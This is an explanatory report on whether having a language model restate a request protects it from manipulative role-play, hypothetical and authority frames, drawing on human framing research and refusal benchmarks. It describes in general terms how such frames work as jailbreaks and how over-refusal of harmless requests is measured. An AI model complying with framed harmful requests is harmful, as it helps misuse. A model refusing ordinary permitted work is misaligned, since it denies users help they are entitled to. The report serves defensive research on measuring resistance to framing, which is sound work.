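# Does making a language model restate a request protect it from manipulative framing?

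## What framing is and how resistance to it is measured

A frame is the wording or setting around a choice or request, and a framing effect is a change in the answer caused by the frame rather than the substance. Psychologists have studied framing effects in people since the early 1980s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show something similar. A model may refuse a plainly worded request but grant the same request when it is part of a story. One possible protection is a restatement step, an instruction to reword the request, or say what is really being asked, before answering. Whether this works depends a good deal on the kind of frame and on how success is defined.

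### The disease problem

The standard example is a pair of short questionnaires. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine the United States preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

- Program A: "200 people will be saved."
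- Program B: one chance in three that all 600 will be saved, and two chances in three that none will be saved.

Of these students 72% chose A and 28% chose B. A second group of 155 read the same story with different options:

- Program C: "400 people will die."
- Program D: one chance in three that nobody will die, and two chances in three that all 600 will die.

Here 22% chose C and 78% chose D. But A and C are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and B and D are the same gamble. The wording alone moved support for the sure option by 50 points. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" makes the outcomes look like gains compared with everyone dying, while "die" makes them look like losses compared with everyone living. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and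 take risks to avoid losses.

The effect is real, though usually smaller than in the original study. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) puts it at about 0.6 standard deviations, and the same figure holds in a data set of more than 100,000 people from 49 countries. In an earlier pooled analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a difference of 22 points.

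### Frames that reword and frames that add

The two frames in the disease problem state the same facts, but many frames do not. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates equivalency frames, which are logically interchangeable (5% unemployment, 95% employment), from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different considerations. For example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Someone who changes position between those two frames has not obviously made a mistake, because safety is a relevant consideration that the free speech frame leaves out.

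Logically equivalent wordings can still convey different information. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie point out that speakers do not choose their words at random. If speakers are more likely to choose wording A when some background fact holds, then a listener who hears A has reason to think that fact is more probable. For example, a doctor who speaks of an 80% survival rate may be hinting at a recommendation. Sher and McKenzie find good evidence that wording conveys information in this way when the frame describes a single proportion, but they are less sure that this matters in problems like the disease problem.

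An obvious remedy for an equivalency frame is to state both sides. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults with four disease-type problems. With the usual wordings, 23.8% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. When each option stated both the good and the bad part of its outcome, 25.0% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. Stating both sides cut the effect from about 24 points to about 10 but did not remove it, even though rewording an equivalency frame loses no information.

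The frames that people use on language models mostly add something, such as a role for the model, a fictional setting, or a credential for the user. They resemble emphasis frames more than the disease problem, but they go further because the added claim may be false. A remedy for one kind of frame may therefore not work for the other. A reader of Program A can recover Program C by subtraction, without checking any facts, but rewording a request can't establish whether the user is a nurse. A faithful restatement keeps the claim and, with it, the frame's influence. Dropping the claim may remove something the answer should depend on, because a nurse and an anonymous stranger can reasonably get different answers to some questions. So restating a request involves an implicit decision about which parts of it are substance.

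### Jailbreaks and the three frames

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish found by computer search, but this report is about those written in ordinary prose, which work through framing.

In a role-play frame, the user tells the model to answer as a character, often one with fewer scruples. In a hypothetical frame, the user places the request inside a story, thought experiment or imagined world, so that the answer appears to have no consequences. In an authority frame, the user claims a profession, official role or permission that would make the request legitimate. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism and puts role-play and fictional framing in the same family, on the grounds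 that both relax the model's constraints by moving it into another context.

Each of the three frames also has honest uses. Novelists write about poisoners, teachers pose hypotheticals, and most people who mention their job are telling the truth. A model that treated every such frame as an attack would resist jailbreaks very well but frustrate all of these users.

### The forms a restatement can take

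The request "I'm a locksmith. How do I open a front door when the key is lost?" is harmless but slightly ambiguous, and it has an authority frame. A restatement step could turn it into any of the following.

| Form | The request after restatement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | How does one open a locked front door without the key? | Drops a credential that may be true and relevant |
| Opposite | How does one stop a front door being opened without the key? | Brings in a frame of its own |
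| Question | Is it acceptable to explain how to open a locked door? | Replaces the task with a judgement about the task |
| Intention | The user wants to get through a locked door, probably for a customer. | Guesses at facts that the words do not contain |

Rewriting a request tests resistance to framing only if the substance stays the same. A rewrite that changes what the user would receive can greatly raise or lower refusal rates. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) took 32 requests to perform a questionable research practice and turned each into a question about whether the practice was acceptable. Refusals across eight models rose from 52% to 88%, but judging a practice is a different task from carrying it out, so the models were no longer refusing quite the same thing. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*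 (2026) started from 265 cases in which a model refused, at least some of the time, to produce usable content, and rewrote each as a request to explain the same topic. In 263 of them, the model then answered on all four tries.

In any of the four forms, either the same model or a second one can write the restatement, which can replace the original request or be appended to it. Using the same model takes few extra resources, but if a role-play has misled that model, its restatement may assume the role-play's premise. A second model can be instructed to describe the text rather than follow it. If the restatement replaces the request, the model answers from the restatement alone, so the frame can affect the answer only through what the restatement preserves. Replacing therefore looks like stronger protection than appending, which keeps the original wording in view while the model answers. But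 replacing also does more harm when the request is innocent, because any detail the restatement omits is lost.

### Measuring resistance

The framing gap is the difference between responses to the same content under two frames. In the disease problem, it is 72% minus 22%, or 50 points. For models, it is usually the refusal rate for the bare request minus the rate for the framed one. In *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write fallacious arguments, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differed by nearly 100 points between a coaching frame and a manipulation frame on the same 80 claims. A gap of zero proves little, because a model that refuses everything or nothing also has no gap.

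Researchers therefore report two other rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Researchers need different test sets to measure them. HarmBench, for instance, supplies harmful requests, while XSTest mixes harmless requests that sound alarming with unsafe counterparts.

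An attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to work out attack success. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted responses into six kinds, including asking for clarification and offering a safer kind of help. Requests for clarification made up about a third of the responses in their experiment, though the automatic labels were rough, and a human rater agreed with 72 of 105. A model that has just restated a request might well ask the user about it, which would lower attack success without raising refusals.

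A restatement step could lower the attack success rate in at least three different ways. The model may discriminate better, refusing more of the harmful requests and no more of the harmless ones. It may undergo a threshold shift, refusing more of everything without telling harmful from harmless any better. Or it may show redirected susceptibility, becoming less influenced by one kind of frame and more influenced by another.

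Signal detection theory separates the first two. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets it out, the sensitivity d' is the distance between the evidence distributions for signal and for noise, in units of their spread, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. For refusals, harmful requests are the signal:

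d' = z(refusal of harmful) − z(refusal of harmless)

c = −½ [z(refusal of harmful) + z(refusal of harmless)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher d' means better separation, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Invented case | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
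|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restatement step | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| After: threshold shift | 90% | 27% | 1.89 | −0.33 |
| After: better discrimination | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

For the first row, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d' is about 1.9. In the second row, the model refuses 30 more of every 100 harmful requests, but also 22 more of every 100 harmless ones. Its d' is unchanged, and telling the model to be stricter would have made it just as cautious. In the third row, the model refuses as many harmful requests as in the second with no increase in over-refusal, and d' rises to about 2.9. The criterion also drops a little, so the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and somewhat stricter. If every request that escapes refusal gets a harmful answer, the attack success rate falls from 40% to 10% in both the second and third rows, so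 a test using only harmful requests could not distinguish them.

Pure threshold shifts like this do occur. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank white image to requests that didn't mention an image. This raised the refusal rate of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, from 76.9% to 92.5% for harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% for harmless ones. d' works out at about 2.4 both with and without the image, so the model refused more often but was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In other models, the same image lowered refusal rates for both kinds of request.

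Added instructions seem to behave similarly. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, at three levels of explicitness. From the vaguest level to the most explicit, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. None of the eight was quite a restatement step; the closest was an instruction to classify or transform a text without following it. They also tested the three most advanced models on only about 30 requests each. Still, a restatement step is usually an added instruction, so we should probably expect it to shift the threshold until results on harmless requests show otherwise.

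Redirected susceptibility needs a different check, because d' under a single frame cannot reveal it. Druckman's experiment with the disease problem shows it in people. With the neutral labels "Program A" and "Program B", 68% of students chose the sure option under the "saved" wording and 24% under the "die" wording, a gap of 44 points. Druckman then relabelled the options as the Democrats' and the Republicans' programmes. The gap shrank to 15 points when the student's own party backed the sure option, and to 11 when the other party did. The wording now mattered less, but the students were following the party labels instead. Under the "saved" wording, 74% chose the sure option when it carried their own party's label and only 29% when it carried the other's. Druckman argues, fairly, that a party label is at least relevant information, but the same isn't true of every cue that a restatement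 might introduce. Detecting redirected susceptibility in a model requires measuring the effects of several frames before and after the restatement step and looking at each separately, since a gain on one could hide a loss on another in an average.

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence for harmful and for harmless requests is equally spread out. It also gives no finite value when a model refuses all or none of a set of requests, so researchers add a small correction to the counts. Because d' depends on how hard the requests are, it is more reliable for comparing one model before and after a change on the same requests than for ranking models across studies. It is calculated from refusals, so it can't show whether a model recognised a harmful request but answered it anyway.

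A test of resistance to framing must also put some of its harmless requests in the frame. Suppose a model learned to refuse all role-play. If the test used role-play for the harmful requests and stated the harmless ones plainly, the model would refuse all of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. Its d' would be very high, even though it was reacting to the frame as much as ever. Only harmless role-play requests would show this, because the model would refuse them too.

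## People asked to justify a choice or think longer

If framing effects come from careless reading, the wording should have less effect on people who explain their choices or think longer about them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly with the disease problem. Some early experiments seemed to confirm it, but larger ones have provided much weaker support.

### Giving a reason for the choice

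Experimenters usually ask everyone which option they prefer, and add a one-sentence instruction asking one group to explain briefly why. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) reviewed the early experiments of this kind, then ran a much larger one.

Miller and Fagley (1991) gave each person one version of the disease problem and of several choices between monetary gambles, and asked half of the participants for a rationale. In two problems, the wording affected only people who gave no rationale, and in a third it affected only people who gave one. In the rest, they found no framing effect in either group, although several of these effects were well documented. Because the experiment mostly failed to produce framing effects, it provides little evidence about whether asking for a rationale removes them.

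Takemura got different results in two studies. In the 1994 study, people who justified their choice showed no framing effect. In the 1993 study, 54% of those who justified their choice took the gamble in the gain frame and 81% took it in the loss frame. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people preferred the gamble under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagree, and they seem right, because a shift in choices doesn't have to cross 50% to be a framing effect. The 27-point gap is larger than the 22 points typical of studies modelled on the disease problem.

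Sieck and Yates (1997) found that writing down reasons for a choice reduced the framing effect in the disease problem, but only when people first spent 50 minutes thinking about it. Even then, the share of people choosing the sure option differed by 18 points between the two wordings. It is also hard to tell whether the written reasons caused the reduction because, as LeBoeuf and Shafir point out, people may have been thinking less about the original wording after such a long wait.

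The samples were also small. Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, note that Takemura's 1994 study and a similar one by Igou and Bless had 25 to 45 people per condition, each making a single choice. With so few people, the results for two wordings have to differ by roughly 21 to 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a framing effect of ordinary size could easily go undetected among the people who gave reasons. Showing that justification shrinks the effect is harder still, because the effects with and without justification would have to differ by about 30 to 40 points.

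Two other teams, Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990), asked all their participants for reasons and still found framing effects. Without a comparison group, they couldn't tell whether giving reasons had made the effects smaller. But in 1998, Stanovich and West wrote that the benefit of giving a rationale had "already been demonstrated".

### Seven problems with and without reasons

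LeBoeuf and Shafir recruited 365 Princeton undergraduates and used seven framing problems instead of one or two. Each student saw one version of a problem, and half had to briefly justify every choice. All of them completed a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. If more thought protects people, the framing effects should have been smaller among students who justified their choices and among those who scored high on the questionnaire.

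All seven problems produced clear framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 68% under the "die" wording. In a choice between cancer treatments, 27% preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates and 51% when they read mortality rates. (Two of the problems changed slightly more than the description. In one, for instance, people had lost either a $20 theatre ticket or a $20 note before deciding whether to buy a ticket.)

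Neither kind of extra thought made a consistent difference. Of the 28 statistical interactions that LeBoeuf and Shafir tested, one was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. That one was in the cancer problem, where the wording reliably affected only the students who justified their choice, the opposite of what we would expect if justification protected against framing. Across all problems, students' answers matched the direction of the frame 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no influence. The correlation between following the frame and need for cognition was 0.02.

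The students who wrote a sentence of explanation may not have thought any harder than the others. LeBoeuf and Shafir respond that their instruction was almost identical to the one in the studies that reported success. That is a fair reply to those studies, but it doesn't show that the instruction made anyone think more. They have better evidence for the questionnaire, because its scores predicted how people behaved in a second experiment.

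### Seeing one frame or both

In that experiment, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and both versions of a problem about two political candidates, about 25 minutes apart. LeBoeuf and Shafir changed the names of the programmes and candidates between versions to make the repetition less obvious. Students counted as consistent if they chose the same underlying option in both versions of a problem.

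Students who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, were more consistent. In the disease problem, 79% of them gave matching answers to the two versions, compared with 65% of low scorers. In the candidate problem, the figures were 68% and 56%. But on the first version each student saw, 25% of those given the "saved" wording chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those given the "die" wording, and need for cognition made no detectable difference to this gap.

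So the careful students were good at avoiding contradictions, but the frame could still have influenced their answers. Suppose a student reads the "saved" version first and picks the sure option. Fifty minutes later she recognises the same problem in the "die" version and sticks with her answer. If she had read the versions in the opposite order, she might well have picked the gamble and stuck with that. She would look consistent either way, but the first wording would have determined both answers.

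Even this kind of consistency depends on noticing that the two problems are the same. When Levin and colleagues (2002) separated the versions by a week, need for cognition no longer predicted who would be consistent. The distinction between answering consistently and resisting the influence of the first version also explains part of the disagreement in the literature. Stanovich and West reported smaller framing effects in people with greater cognitive ability, but they showed participants both versions and didn't report whether ability reduced the influence of the one seen first.

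### Reasoning inside the frame

LeBoeuf and Shafir explain these results by comparing choices with language. When people hear a sentence, they automatically convert its surface form into an underlying meaning. They don't seem to do anything similar with descriptions of options. Most people agree that saving a third of a group is the same as losing two thirds of it, but someone who reads only about the people saved has no reason to work out how many are lost.

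People can then think carefully about the problem only as it was described to them. A person might reason that it would be wrong to gamble with 200 lives that are certain to be saved, and could defend that respectable reason at length. A person who reads about 400 certain deaths could argue just as sensibly that a programme guaranteeing so many deaths is unacceptable while there is a chance of preventing them all. Neither has made a mistake that rereading would reveal. LeBoeuf and Shafir write that framing effects "emerge from sincere attitudes rather than careless processing".

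In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020), people listed their arguments while considering a problem of this type. People in the gain frame listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than people in the loss frame, and these differences statistically accounted for at least part of the framing effect. If wording influences which arguments come to mind, asking for arguments could leave the effect unchanged or even strengthen it. Igou and Bless found larger framing effects when people processed the problem more thoroughly. Presumably the same could happen to someone who restates the disease problem in their own words but still describes it in terms of people saved.

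The mechanism would also explain why other ways of making people take a decision seriously have done so little. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite studies in which experts were as susceptible to framing as novices, and others in which financial incentives did not help.

### Studies in which more thought went with smaller effects

Some researchers have found the opposite, but it matters whether they manipulated how much people thought or only measured it. In *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects*, Smith and Levin (1996) measured people's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking, and gave them one version of a problem, about money in one experiment and medical treatment in another. Only people with low scores showed framing effects. However, people who enjoy thinking may differ from others in many other ways, such as their skill with numbers. LeBoeuf and Shafir did not reproduce the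 difference in their own experiment, which they note had more participants. They also note that Smith and Levin's high scorers still leaned in the direction of the frame.

Martiny-Huenger and colleagues tried to vary how much people deliberated in three experiments, with 53, 53 and 69 students. Participants made 54 or 78 choices each in a simulated negotiation over land, for small amounts of real money. In one trial, for example, a participant could keep 4 of 20 hectares for certain or take a 30% chance of keeping 16. The outcomes were described as gains in half of the trials and as losses in the other half. Before starting, some participants memorised and wrote down a plan to "think carefully" whenever they had to decide. Others made a plan to respond fast and spontaneously, or made no plan.

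The careful plan was associated with a smaller framing effect in all three experiments, but it didn't make people better at choosing the more profitable option. In the example above, the gamble is worth 4.8 hectares on average, so a participant who wants to earn as much as possible over many trials should take it. Participants chose the gamble about 60% of the time when it was worth more and under about 40% of the time when it was worth less, but those with the careful plan responded no more strongly to such differences than the rest.

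Martiny-Huenger and colleagues conclude that deliberation may do little more than delay the first response that comes to mind, which gives an alternative time to emerge. If the first response is the biased one, the delay will look like better reasoning. More random choices can't explain the result, since they should also have weakened people's response to the value of the options. Still, the result is a useful warning that a framing gap can shrink without any improvement in how people use the relevant information.

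These experiments are weaker evidence that careful thinking reduces framing effects than they first appear. The first compared careful people only with people who planned to be quick, so haste may have enlarged the effect rather than care reducing it. In the second, the comparison group had no plan, but the careful group took no longer than they did, at about 8.5 seconds per choice. In the third, people without a plan took 9.9 seconds, not much less than the careful group's 11.0. Every participant also saw dozens of gain and loss trials mixed together, which gave them many more chances to notice the role of the wording than someone who reads the disease problem once. The careful participants may have been better at using those chances.

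### Comparing ways of making people reflect

Researchers had used many techniques to encourage reflection without checking which of them worked. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared five of them in an online experiment with 1,748 people in the UK. They measured performance on a four-question reflection test, not a framing effect. The test's questions tempt people towards a wrong answer. For example, one asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second.

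Isler and Yilmaz (2022) followed this with a larger comparison, *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, which tested 3,667 people across 18 conditions using five reasoning problems. The table gives each technique's effect as the difference from a control group, in standard deviations. A dash means the comparison did not include that technique.

| Technique | What participants did | Isler and colleagues | Isler and Yilmaz |
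|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Took at least 10 or 20 seconds over each question | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Memory recall | Described a time when careful reasoning had paid off | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Appeal to reason | Read an instruction to rely on reason rather than emotion | – | 0.01 |
| Payment | Earned £0.20 for each correct answer | – | 0.18 |
| Justification | Explained each answer in a sentence or more | 0.47 | 0.19 |
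| Short training | Tried three trick questions and saw the answers | – | 0.31 |
| Long training | Also read explanations and wrote a summary | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Long training with justification | Did both | 0.54 | – |

The effects of 0.06 and below are indistinguishable from zero, and all the others are statistically significant. In the larger experiment, people in the control groups got 2.24 of the five problems right on average. Those who justified their answers got about 2.5, and those with the long training got about 3.2. Adding justification to the training had no clear benefit in the 2020 experiment.

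Time delay may have failed at first because Isler and colleagues only asked people to wait 20 seconds, and 45% of them answered at least one question early. Memory recall had a similar problem, since about a fifth of the people assigned to it never finished the study. In the follow-up, Isler and Yilmaz made it impossible to answer early, and the delay still had no effect. Time pressure, however, lowered scores by about 0.4 standard deviations. Many experiments compare hurried people with delayed people, and this can make delay look helpful when the only effect is that hurrying lowers scores.

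People who read the appeal to reason reported relying on reason much more than the control groups did (by 0.93 standard deviations), but they solved no more problems. They either believed they were reasoning better or thought they ought to say so. Researchers who relied on these self-reports would have judged the appeal one of the most effective techniques available.

### Finding a mistake and finding another description

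The instructions that improved scores gave people a specific task to do with each answer, or showed them the kind of mistake to look for. Those that failed gave people extra time or encouragement without telling them how to use it. Payment is a partial exception, since it helped a little without any guidance.

When people give their reasons may also matter. In one of Isler and Yilmaz's conditions, people answered under a five-second limit, then saw their answer again and had to wait and explain their reasoning before confirming or changing it. Their final scores were no better than the control groups'. They may have looked for reasons to keep the answer they had already given, although the hurried start could also explain the result.

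These findings may not carry over to framing. Isler and Yilmaz caution that the training may have worked because it resembled the test. Justification has a different limitation. Someone who tries to explain why passing the second runner puts them in first place has a good chance of noticing the mistake. But if they justify choosing Program A by saying it will certainly save 200 people, that is true, and they won't find an error however long they look. This would explain why much the same instruction helped with reasoning problems but had no reliable effect on LeBoeuf and Shafir's seven framing problems, though none of these studies gave the same people both kinds of task.

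The person given the disease problem doesn't see the other description. When DeKay supplied it, without asking participants to think harder or explain themselves, the framing effect shrank by more than half.

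## People asked to consider the other side, warned or trained

Outside experiments, people usually have to come up with the missing description themselves. Psychologists have tried several ways to get them to do this, or at least to make them wary of the description they were given.

### Listing advantages and disadvantages

Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three imaginary decisions about medical treatment. Some students had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, and a control group chose without making a list. In two of the three decisions, the wording affected the control group's choices but not those of the students who made lists.

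An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ, so a result like this can mislead. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults’ Medical Decision Making*, used much the same procedure with 63 students and 61 people aged 65 or over. Everyone chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a risk of almost immediate death but offered better long-term prospects. Half read survival figures and half read mortality figures. Before choosing, some listed the pros and cons of both treatments, while the rest answered unrelated questions about stress, dental hygiene and fitness.

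The table shows the framing gap in percentage points, meaning the share who chose surgery under the survival wording minus the share who chose it under the mortality wording.

| How the scenario gave the figures | Younger, no list | Younger, list | Older, no list | Older, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of patients alive or dead | 38 | 22 | −1 | 45 |
| Number living or dying in each period | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
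| Average life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |

By Woodhead's test, listing worked for the younger adults, because their two significant gaps of 38 points fell to 22 and 17, which were not significant. But each condition had only about 15 people, fewer than in Takemura's 1994 study of justification, and the remaining 22-point gap is as large as the typical effect in studies of the disease problem. Among the older adults, listing left one large gap almost unchanged, and another appeared where the control group had none. Averaged over both age groups and all three formats, the gap was 24 points without the list and 26 with it. The samples are too small to show that listing does nothing, let alone that it harms older people, but these results make the earlier success look much less secure.

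The instruction could help, because someone who reads that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery, and then has to name a disadvantage, may work out that ten die. But they could just as easily write that radiation requires many trips to hospital, which is true under either wording. Woodhead noticed that older participants often wrote about the experiences of friends and relatives, such as a neighbour's painful radiation treatment, rather than the figures they were given.

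### Putting the problem in one's own words

The wording people use to restate a problem is also a frame. McElroy, Seta and Waring (2007), in *Reflections of the Self*, kept the introduction to the disease problem but showed the outcomes as pie charts, without describing people as saved or dying. Before choosing a plan, 162 students completed sentences in their own words about what would happen to how many people under each plan. Of the 130 who used only positive or only negative wording, 67% wrote negatively, for example about people dying, and 33% wrote positively. Their choices showed the usual framing effect, as those who had written positively tended to prefer the sure option and those who had written negatively tended to gamble.

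Because the students chose their own wording, it may not have caused their choices. Someone already dwelling on the deaths might both write about them and gamble to prevent them. Wording did vary with personality, as 81% of students with low self-esteem wrote negatively, compared with 52% of those with high self-esteem. Zhang and Wang (2008), in *Self-framing, Risk Perception and Risky Choice*, also found that the tone of people's own wording was related to their choices, partly through how much opportunity and threat they perceived. At the least, these experiments show that people who put a problem in their own words don't automatically make it neutral.

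Asking people specifically for the opposite wording would make the result depend less on their outlook. Researchers have tried the same idea on language models, but direct tests in people are hard to find. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, suggest that people who are good with numbers are more likely to convert a description into its opposite unprompted, though that is not a test of instructing people to do so.

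In the closest experiments, researchers supplied the second wording. In one that Woodhead reviews, Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein (1999) asked people to imagine having a chronic disease and taking a drug that would let them live for about 20 years. The drug worked only with one of two others, both of which shortened life. One wording gave the added drug's effect separately, and another gave the total number of years the patient could expect to live. People who read both wordings before choosing showed a smaller framing effect.

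McKee (2001) gave people both wordings of the lung cancer scenarios and still found a framing effect, even when a physician recommended a treatment. McKee's participants chose separately under each wording, while those in the drug experiment could compare the wordings before making a single choice. That may explain the different results, though the two problems also differed in many other ways.

### Considering the opposite

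"Consider the opposite" is an instruction to look for reasons why a first impression or a suggested answer might be wrong. It is meant for biases in which one idea leads people to think of evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. Arkes and colleagues (1988), for example, gave neuropsychologists a short case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. Those who knew the answer overestimated how probable they would have thought it beforehand, an error called hindsight bias. Another group also knew the answer but first had to give a reason for each diagnosis, and according to Woodhead this removed the bias.

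Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tested the technique on 1,221 managers and other employees in the UK public sector. They studied anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Anchoring differs from framing because high and low anchors are different pieces of information, whereas frames are different wordings of the same information.

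Participants set a maximum number of days for answering emails from the public and rated an employee's performance out of 100. Before each answer, they saw a low or a high number. Some also had to give two reasons why the low number was too low or the high number too high. The table gives the average answers.

| Task | Low anchor | Low anchor, two reasons | High anchor, two reasons | High anchor |
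|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 3.7 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 23.7 |
| Performance rating | 69.7 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 88.2 |

Giving reasons narrowed the gap between answers given after low and high anchors from 20 days to 14, and from 19 rating points to 10. All four changes were statistically significant, with effects between 0.23 and 0.76 standard deviations. The anchors still had a large influence, but this is a good result for an exercise that takes a minute or two and needs no instructor.

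It's less clear that people's own reasoning reduced the anchor's effect. Anyone asked to explain why a number is too high learns that the researchers consider it too high, and might lower their estimate for that reason alone. Nagtegaal and colleagues deliberately specified the direction because earlier work had found this more effective than asking for reasons in general. But some participants may still have been suggestible, following the researchers' hint instead of the anchor. A study could test this by asking for reasons against a sensible number and seeing whether people abandoned that too.

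The technique also needs some adapting for frames, because a true description can't be too high or too low the way an anchor can. A person could look for reasons to reject Program A or could describe it from the other side, but only the new description is certain to mention the 400 deaths. Nagtegaal and colleagues do cite one study, by Cheng, Wu and Lin (2014), in which considering the opposite was effective against framing.

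Asking for more counter-arguments can make the technique fail. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that giving two reasons reduced hindsight bias but giving ten did not. This is probably because people judge a position partly by how easily the arguments come to mind. Two reasons against an answer are easy to find, which makes the answer look doubtful. Someone struggling to find an eighth may decide that there is little to say against the answer, in which case the exercise would strengthen the belief it was supposed to weaken.

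Nagtegaal and colleagues therefore first tested their scenarios on six people, asking for three reasons. Most found the first two reasons easy to give and the third harder, so the researchers asked for two in the experiment. The right number probably varies by task.

### Warnings and false authorities

A warning takes less effort than these exercises, but knowing about a bias is often not enough to prevent it. In another experiment that Woodhead reviews, Fischhoff (1977) gave people difficult questions with the correct answers circled and asked them to respond as they would have without the circles. One group also read a description of hindsight bias and an instruction to avoid it, but still showed the bias. Cantarelli, Bellé and Belardinelli (2018) taught people in public service about anchoring, but this did not overcome that bias either.

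Neither experiment concerned framing. Warning people about framing has a further difficulty, because a person who knows that wording influences choices still doesn't know what they would have chosen under the other wording. They can't tell whether their answer needs correcting, or by how much.

Warnings seem to work better when people see that they have already fallen for the trick. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught people to distinguish advertisements that use a legitimate authority, with real expertise in the subject, from those that use an illegitimate one, such as an actor dressed as an expert. Afterward, they found the illegitimate authorities less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive. This corresponds to better discrimination, since a threshold shift would have lowered the influence of both.

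The resistance also extended to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session. But many people think advertising fools others and not themselves, so they have little reason to use a defence even after learning one. In a further experiment, Sagarin and colleagues showed people that a bogus authority had just influenced their own judgement, which produced the strongest resistance.

The lesson depended on the advertisement containing something a viewer could check, such as an actor's lack of medical training or an expert speaking about the wrong subject. A bare claim to be a doctor contains no such detail.

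### Training

Longer training can combine warnings with explanations, practice and feedback. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020) tested framing directly, using questionnaires before and after compulsory statistics courses in Argentina. The courses covered probability, sampling and effect size. The questionnaires were completed by 79 medical students and 93 medical residents.

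Among the students, several effects were smaller after the course, including the one seen in the disease problem. Among the residents, that effect was not statistically significant before the course, and its estimated size barely changed. The effect of describing a treatment by its chance of success or its chance of failure did not shrink in the residents. Their course lasted two months and the students' lasted a semester, which may explain some of the difference. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questionnaire twice.

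There is more evidence on other biases. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of training, with 10,941 participants. Pooling 41 of them, they estimate that training reduces bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. The true effect may well be smaller, because all of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods and there were some signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

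The results look more encouraging in *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018), a review of health research in which the intervention was at least partly successful in 60 of 87 studies. That total counts a small improvement on one measure the same as the complete removal of a bias. It also combines all biases and includes techniques such as visual aids, which change the information rather than the person. Only 14 of the studies targeted framing effects, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about them.

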